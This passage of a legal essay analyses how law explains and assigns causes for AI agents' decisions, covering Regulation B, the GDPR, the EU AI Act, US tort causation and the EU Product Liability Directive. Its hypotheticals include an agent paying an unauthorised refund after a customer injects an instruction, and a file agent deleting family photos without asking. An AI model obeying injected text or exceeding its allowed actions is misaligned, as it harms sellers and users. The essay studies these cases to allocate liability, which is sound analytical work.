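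The CFPB has since amended Regulation B in a final rule published in April, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), but left section 1002.9, the part about reasons, unchanged. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A separate rule, summarised by KPMG (2026), narrows the CFPB's requirements on small business lending.

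The April rule removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Neutral criteria are now unlawful under the regulation only if they act as proxies for characteristics such as race and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. Anyone challenging a neutral criterion must therefore show something close to an acting reason, whereas the size of an effect might once have been enough. If an agent starts refusing applicants from certain postcodes without being told to, it is unclear whose intention counts.

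This change may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued the CFPB over it on October 29, 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

### When the reason is not about the applicant

The commentary distinguishes scoring systems from "judgmental" ones. The CFPB's 2026 rule keeps the definition that treats any credit system without the required statistical basis as judgmental, which would probably include an agent built on a general-purpose language model. The reasons given for its decision would then have to relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but if the agent decided alone, there may be no such person.

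A court could read "person" as including the agent, or ask what the bank reviewed through the agent. Even then, the log would show that the agent reviewed the applicant's income, the news story and much else. The bank would need something like the replays to find the *principal* reasons among these, because the commentary's two methods of comparing averages apply only to scores.

The memory is harder to deal with because it made a 40-point difference but is not in the applicant's record. A notice that left it out would be incomplete, but one that said only "our system favours cautious decisions" would closely resemble the statement about internal policies that Regulation B calls insufficient. The regulation seems to assume that the reasons for a refusal are facts about the applicant, but an agent can refuse because of a memory, an injected line or a faulty tool. A bank that discovers such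 a cause would do better to decide the application again without it than to search for acceptable wording.

According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. This is closer to Mill's full list of conditions than to a principal reason. The bank doesn't have to choose a principal reason, and the customer could find an error in a factor that the bank considered minor. But an agent may read hundreds of items in one run, most of which make no difference to the result, and it is debatable whether the agent "used" all of them.

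### Dun & Bradstreet and changes to a person's data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

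Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating her score. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. Equal weights also do not imply equal contributions, since someone can be average on one factor and far below average on another. An expert appointed by a second Austrian court proposed that the company disclose the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. Anyone could calculate attribution scores from these and a baseline.

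According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, so a bank could not satisfy the duty by sending an applicant its agent's entire log.

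The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This closely resembles the counterfactual account. In the loan agent's case, the bank could tell the applicant that earning 20% more would hardly have helped, which contradicts the agent's stated reason and is more useful. The bank could also say that approval would have been much more likely without the news about the employer, although it is debatable whether a news story about a company counts as the applicant's personal data.

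The suggestion is narrower than the counterfactual account because it covers only changes to personal data. It therefore leaves out the memory about cautious decisions, although a description of the procedure "actually applied" should arguably mention that memory. The suggestion is also not binding, and it does not settle which changes to report. In the scorecard example, a lender could truthfully say that either a better payment history alone or modest improvements in three areas would have been enough. The applicant might find one of these much easier to achieve.

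An agent that samples its actions raises another difficulty, because the same data can lead to different results. Removing the news story raises the applicant's chance of approval from 15% to 65%, and the Court did not have to consider whether that counts as "a different result". The applicant could also point out that a second attempt with the same data would have a 15% chance of success.

A company can't refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. The CJEU also held that national law may not impose a blanket ban on access when a trade secret is at stake.

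### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act adds three relevant duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists types of high-risk system, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Mahale sets out when each duty applies to systems on that list.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | The deployer, here the bank | Explain a decision to a person it affects | August 2, 2026 |
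| 73(6) | The provider, which supplies the system | Investigate a serious incident | August 2, 2026 |
| 12 | The provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | December 2, 2027 |

Logging was also due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted that July, postponed it. One reason given was that the technical standards were not ready.

Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". "Main elements" is similar to Regulation B's "principal reason(s)", but the Article gives no method for choosing them. Mahale argues that the right does not cover how the system produced its output. The wording supports this, since it mentions the system's role and the decision but not the system's processing. However, one of the Act's explanatory,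 non-binding recitals states that the explanation should help people exercise their rights. This supports a broader reading, because an applicant who learns only that an agent recommended refusal and the bank agreed has little to challenge.

Article 86 is also harder to invoke than Mahale suggests. Mahale calls its trigger "unusually claimant-friendly" because the person only has to *consider* the impact adverse, but the decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the perceived harm must be to the person's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR may apply instead if the loan agent decides alone. Article 86 may matter more when an employee makes the final decision on the agent's advice.

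The logging duty may not produce a useful record when it takes effect. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The loan agent's provider could perhaps comply by recording each decision and any errors, without recording which memories the agent retrieved. Mahale found no further detail in the European Commission's request for technical standards, in which the Commission simply requests standards covering everything in Article 12. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until August 20, 2026, and may be more specific.

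Logs can also disappear long before anyone asks for them. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but need to keep logs for only six months. Banks keep their logs under rules on financial records, which were not written to preserve evidence of what caused an agent's decision.

Article 73(6) comes closest to requiring an explanation of what caused an agent's action. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of "the causes of the incident". Because "causes" is again plural, the provider does not have to select one.

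Serious incidents under the Act include deaths, serious damage to property, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An ordinary loan refusal would not qualify, but a discriminatory one could. If it did, deleting the memory from the live agent to see the effect could break the rule, while replaying the run on a copy should be safe. The rule restricts only investigations, so it would not stop an agent that keeps serving customers from overwriting the same memory.

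Mahale concludes that for about sixteen months, people have a right to an explanation (Article 86) and providers have a duty to investigate (Article 73), but nobody has to keep a record that would support either. This is mostly right about the AI Act, although banks have other record-keeping duties. But the postponement may go further than Mahale assumes. Mahale says it covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and the first section contains Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. Articles 86 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that its loan agent will not legally be high-risk until December 2027, and that it owes no explanation under Article 86 before then.

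An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators left the article's date unchanged, so postponing it in practice makes no sense. The text supports both arguments, and a court may have to choose between them. Until one does, someone who is refused a loan by a fully automated agent has a safer claim under the GDPR.

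## How liability law picks a cause

Someone who finds out why an agent acted may still have no right to compensation. To win damages, people usually have to show that another party's wrongful conduct caused their loss. US courts first ask whether the conduct was a cause in fact, meaning that it contributed to the harm at all. They then ask whether the harm is within the scope of liability, meaning that it is the kind of harm this party should have to pay for.

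To apply both stages to order A-17, suppose the customer planted the injected line and the $240 belonged to an independent seller on the shop's website. The seller could sue the customer, the model's developer, and the shop, which didn't enforce the limit. Courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the seller might have to rely on contract or fraud instead, but the causal questions would be similar.

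### The but-for test

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third* treats conduct as a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. (The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and its Restatements summarise US law but do not bind courts.) Wrongful conduct only has to be one of the factual causes, so at this stage a court does not need to identify a principal cause or decide whether the shop's missing limit mattered more than the model's training.

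The test applies only to wrongful conduct. The payment company also made the refund possible, but it did nothing wrong, so the test excludes it. This restriction also rules out most of the factors that tied with the missing limit under the counterfactual account. For the developer, it means the comparison is with a model trained with reasonable care, not with having no model.

The seller must prove causation on the balance of probabilities. A draft comment in the Restatement on toxic-substance cases suggests how a court might use replay figures. If a study shows that exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, courts have generally let a jury find that the exposure caused a particular person's illness. This amounts to requiring a probability of necessity above one half, because (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ exceeds 1/2 exactly when p₁ is more than twice p₀.

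The injected line raises the refund rate from 80% to 90%, so the customer's act fails the test. The missing limit raises the rate from 0% to 90%, so it passes. The developer's conduct passes if a carefully trained model would have paid the refund in fewer than 45% of runs. These cut-offs are only a guide, since the same comment warns courts against turning scientific thresholds into fixed legal rules.

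Holding people liable for every but-for cause would make some innocent parties liable. Du and Chen describe an attacker who programs an agent to misbehave only when it receives a message from an innocent one. The innocent agent's message is then a but-for cause of the harm. Their software therefore reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, and labels an agent culpable only if the agent broke a duty and the breach made a difference to the harm.

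### Two causes that were each enough

It would be strange if the customer escaped liability just because the shop's agent had a memory that would probably have led to the same refund. Courts faced this problem in *Anderson*, a 1920 Minnesota case in which a railway's fire merged with another fire and burned someone's property. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health law centre at Harvard, the case has long stood for the rule that a wrongdoer can be liable even when another cause was enough to produce the same harm.

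Section 27 of the Restatement adopts this rule. If several acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm". Wright's NESS test gives a similar result. For order A-17, we compare the refund rate with each text alone to the rate with neither. Each text far more than doubles the rate, so the customer's act counts as a factual cause after all. However, section 27 refers to physical harm, so the seller would have to persuade a court to extend it to lost money.

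The memory might be nobody's fault. As Sebok explains in *Damages*, a wrongdoer's act is still a cause in fact under section 27 when there is a second sufficient cause. A later section of the Restatement, on remedies, covers how much each party pays. It makes two wrongdoers liable for all or part of the damages and deals separately with cases where one cause was innocent. So a finding that the memory was innocent could change what the customer owes, but not whether the line was a cause.

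Earlier Restatements also allowed courts to test whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Garmisa (2021) reports that the third Restatement dropped this test, and that the highest court in Massachusetts then adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The older test came closer to measuring how much a cause contributed. Without it, the first stage is less like the attribution account and more like a yes-or-no question.

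English law has its own exception to the but-for test. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that issues non-binding legal statements on technology, published a statement on AI harms in 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the Taskforce's view that courts could apply the principle of "material contribution" to AI. The principle applies when several parties each broke a duty and contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. It would suit a case where an agent made a harmful decision after many small errors by different companies. It fits order A-17 less well, because the line and the memory were each usually sufficient.

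### How strong a reason the law requires

US discrimination law shows that lawmakers can choose how strong a cause has to be. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a worker who alleges age discrimination must prove that age was a but-for cause of the employer's decision, not just that it played some part.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court applied the but-for test to Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Court explained that a decision can have several but-for causes, and that a court can find them by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Suppose an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman who was attracted to men. His sex and his attraction to men were both but-for causes, so the employer fired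 him because of sex. Title VII doesn't require the forbidden factor to be the principal reason, though another law could. The Court noted that Congress could have written "primarily because of" if it had wanted that requirement.

Since 1991, Title VII has also had a weaker test. A worker can establish a violation by showing that a forbidden characteristic was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if there were others. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can still declare the practice unlawful, order the employer to stop it and award legal fees, but cannot award damages or reinstatement.

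Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant, and replays give the same figures as for order A-17. Here the applicant's protected characteristic takes the place of the line, and a gap in employment takes the place of the memory. Changing the characteristic lowers the rejection rate only from 90% to 80%.

| | But-for cause required | Motivating factor enough |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Age, under *Gross* | Sex, under Title VII |
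| Likely result | The applicant loses | The applicant wins, but the employer can avoid damages |

The second result assumes that a court would treat what moved the agent as the employer's own motive. The causal facts are the same in both columns. No rule like section 27 applies in the but-for column, even though the characteristic alone might have been enough for a rejection. A worker whose employer had two sufficient reasons, one lawful and one unlawful, is much better off under the motivating-factor test.

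### Scope of liability and intervening acts

The Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In its standard example, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was a but-for cause of the injury, but it was careless because the gun might go off, not because it was heavy. The hunter is therefore not liable for the broken toe.

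The same rule covers intervening acts, which are events or other people's conduct that contribute to the harm after the defendant's mistake. Defendants often argue that someone else's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation, and Hart and Honoré's theory supports this. Under the Restatement, the argument fails if that act was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. A refund limit exists partly to stop fraud, so a shop that failed to enforce one can't easily avoid liability by blaming a fraudulent customer.

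| Defendant | Cause in fact | Within the scope of liability |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, for planting the line | Yes, if section 27 applies | Yes, since the refund was the aim |
| The shop, for leaving the limit unenforced | Yes | Probably, since unapproved refunds are the risk that a limit guards against |
| The developer, for careless training | Only if a careful model would have paid much less often | Depends on how the court describes the risk |

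The last entry is uncertain because foreseeability depends on how specifically we describe what happened. Few people would have predicted that a memory about ratings would combine with a line in a message about order A-17, but many know that language models sometimes follow instructions from strangers. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that developers should not escape liability for personal injuries merely because an agent caused them in a novel or obscure way. This seems right for dangers that are well known in general terms, because otherwise developers would be better protected from lawsuits the more complicated their agents' reasoning was.

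English lawyers see less risk of liability for developers of general-purpose models. In its summary of the Taskforce's statement, the law firm Freshfields says that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable, while foundation model developers will usually not be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. On that view, the seller would have a better claim against the shop than against the model's developer.

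A defendant could also argue that the agent itself broke the chain of causation. Intervening acts are usually either natural events, such as storms, or human acts. APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, agrees with the Taskforce that the outputs of foundation models do not fit neatly into either category. An analysis by the California Legislature warned that defendants might try to avoid liability by pointing to an AI system's independence.

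California has barred that argument since January 1, 2026. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend against a claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants may still present other evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The shop could not blame the agent's decision to pay, but it could still blame the customer or show that the seller would have lost the money anyway.

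### Whether the agent's intentions should matter

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, which is a problem if an AI agent has no intentions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that courts should presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, instead of looking for actual intentions. Courts would hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to objective standards such as reasonable care. A company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing an employee with an agent.

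Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the law asks what people actually had in mind largely to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors in a case about online threats to show that the defendant understood the threatening nature of the messages, because punishing people without that proof might deter lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI programs have no such freedom to protect and do not censor themselves for fear of being sued.

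They also point out that tort law already treats some unwanted consequences as intended. Someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as having desired it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage and destroys Alice's car. Under the tort rule he intends to destroy the car, but under Ward and colleagues' definition he does not, because destroying it was not his reason for acting.

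Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, give the best reply. They agree that humans and companies should bear responsibility, but they think courts should sometimes treat an agent's conduct as intentional. Legal intent, in their view, is a tool for allocating responsibility, and courts already infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. They list five factors that favour treating an agent's conduct as intentional:

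- it chooses its own means or starts actions without real-time human control
- it keeps pursuing a goal when obstacles arise
- its designers built it to make people trust or rely on it
- nobody can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- it operates where mistakes are especially dangerous, or with vulnerable people

To show that agents can meet the second condition, Gervais and Nay ran 50 trials in which failures accumulated during a task. The agents never drifted to a different goal, even when they gave up. In extreme conditions, some switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic code by hand, which their prompts had not suggested. This is good evidence that agents persist with a task, but weaker evidence about goals that nobody gave them, which are most likely to surprise a court.

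Only the first two factors have much to do with an agent's goals. The fourth makes it easier to treat conduct as intentional when nobody can find out why the agent acted. That may be a sensible way to stop companies from avoiding liability by blaming a system they don't understand, but it determines who should pay without identifying the agent's reason for acting.

Their stronger point is that an agent's conduct can be evidence of what humans did wrong. With only the memory, the refund agent rarely paid once it had a top rating. This suggests that the shop gave the agent a reason to overpay, and a court could use that evidence to judge whether the shop set the agent up carelessly. Making liability itself depend on the reason the agent acted on would be risky, because in the actual run the agent had both texts, and the replays could not show which reason it acted on. The seller would then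 lose because the agent had two bad reasons instead of one. Ayres and Balkin's approach avoids this result.

### Early rulings and proposed laws

Experts at the law firm Pinsent Masons say courts have examined liability for AI harms in only a few cases so far. Two prominent rulings concern a chatbot and a search engine rather than agents that carry out tasks, but both are relevant to who can blame whom.

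*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) followed the suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The companies argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool that responded to its users. A federal court in Florida let the case continue. According to Gervais and Nay, the court focused on whether the companies' design choices had created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, and did not treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive. At that stage, a US court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death.

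In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own expression and rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. If courts apply the same reasoning to agents, a company could find it harder to present an agent's action as somebody else's.

Lawmakers may answer some of the remaining questions first. The White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt whether current US law covers rogue agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several senators to hold both makers and users of advanced models liable for the models' misuse.

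### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has made it easier for some claimants to win without finding out why an agent acted. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026.

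The Directive covers only people, not companies, and only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that the Directive does not cover money an agent loses, so it would not help the seller. But suppose a family buys an agent to organise its files. An email contains an injected line, the agent's memory includes a note that users like tidy folders, and the agent deletes the family's photos without asking.

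The family would have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. The Directive helps in several ways:

1. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require it to do so in an understandable form.
2. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
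3. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the family shows that what it is asking the court to presume is likely.

For example, the family might establish that an agent with no confirmation step before deletion is defective. Lost files are a typical result of that defect, so the family need not show whether the line, the memory or something else prompted the deletion. The company can rebut the presumption, perhaps by using replays to show that the photos would have been deleted even with a confirmation step. The two sides can still dispute the cause, but the company, which has the logs and the model, now has to produce most of the evidence.

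The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that never recorded which memories its agent retrieved may not be breaching it. The family would then need the presumption for excessively difficult cases. This limit gives companies some reason to record less, although without records they would also find it harder to rebut a presumption.

The Directive also makes it less important to choose between the attacker and the manufacturer. Recital 55 (Council of the European Union, 2024) gives the example of a third party who exploits a security vulnerability. If the vulnerability makes the product defective, the attack does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The family's negligence can reduce it, for instance if they failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage. If the underlying model was defective, its developer can be liable too, and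 the family can claim the full amount from either company.

Member states have to put these rules into national law, and some are late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent its bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Claims outside the Directive, including the seller's, still depend mostly on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive with its own rebuttable presumption of causation but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and centre-right members opposed them.

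### Which accounts the legal tests resemble

The but-for test is the counterfactual account applied to wrongful conduct, and section 27 adds the necessity account for cases with backup causes. Both tests are also partly contrastive, since the court compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done.

Courts narrow a long list of causes to a few liable parties mostly by applying norms. These norms determine which conduct is wrongful before anyone asks about causation, and the scope of liability depends on which risks made the conduct wrongful. The norm-based account is therefore the closest match for how courts select causes. Judges do not usually go on to choose the party whose conduct was most abnormal, because several parties can be liable for the same harm.

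Attribution matters when a court divides the damages. Many US courts assign each party a percentage of responsibility. Unlike an attribution score, this percentage usually reflects how badly the party behaved as well as how much it contributed. A court could therefore assign the customer a larger percentage than the shop, even though the missing limit had a much larger effect in the replays.

A defendant's reason for acting matters mainly in claims such as fraud or intentional discrimination. Even in discrimination claims, *Gross* and the motivating-factor test differ on how much the reason must have influenced the action, and neither requires it to be the principal reason.
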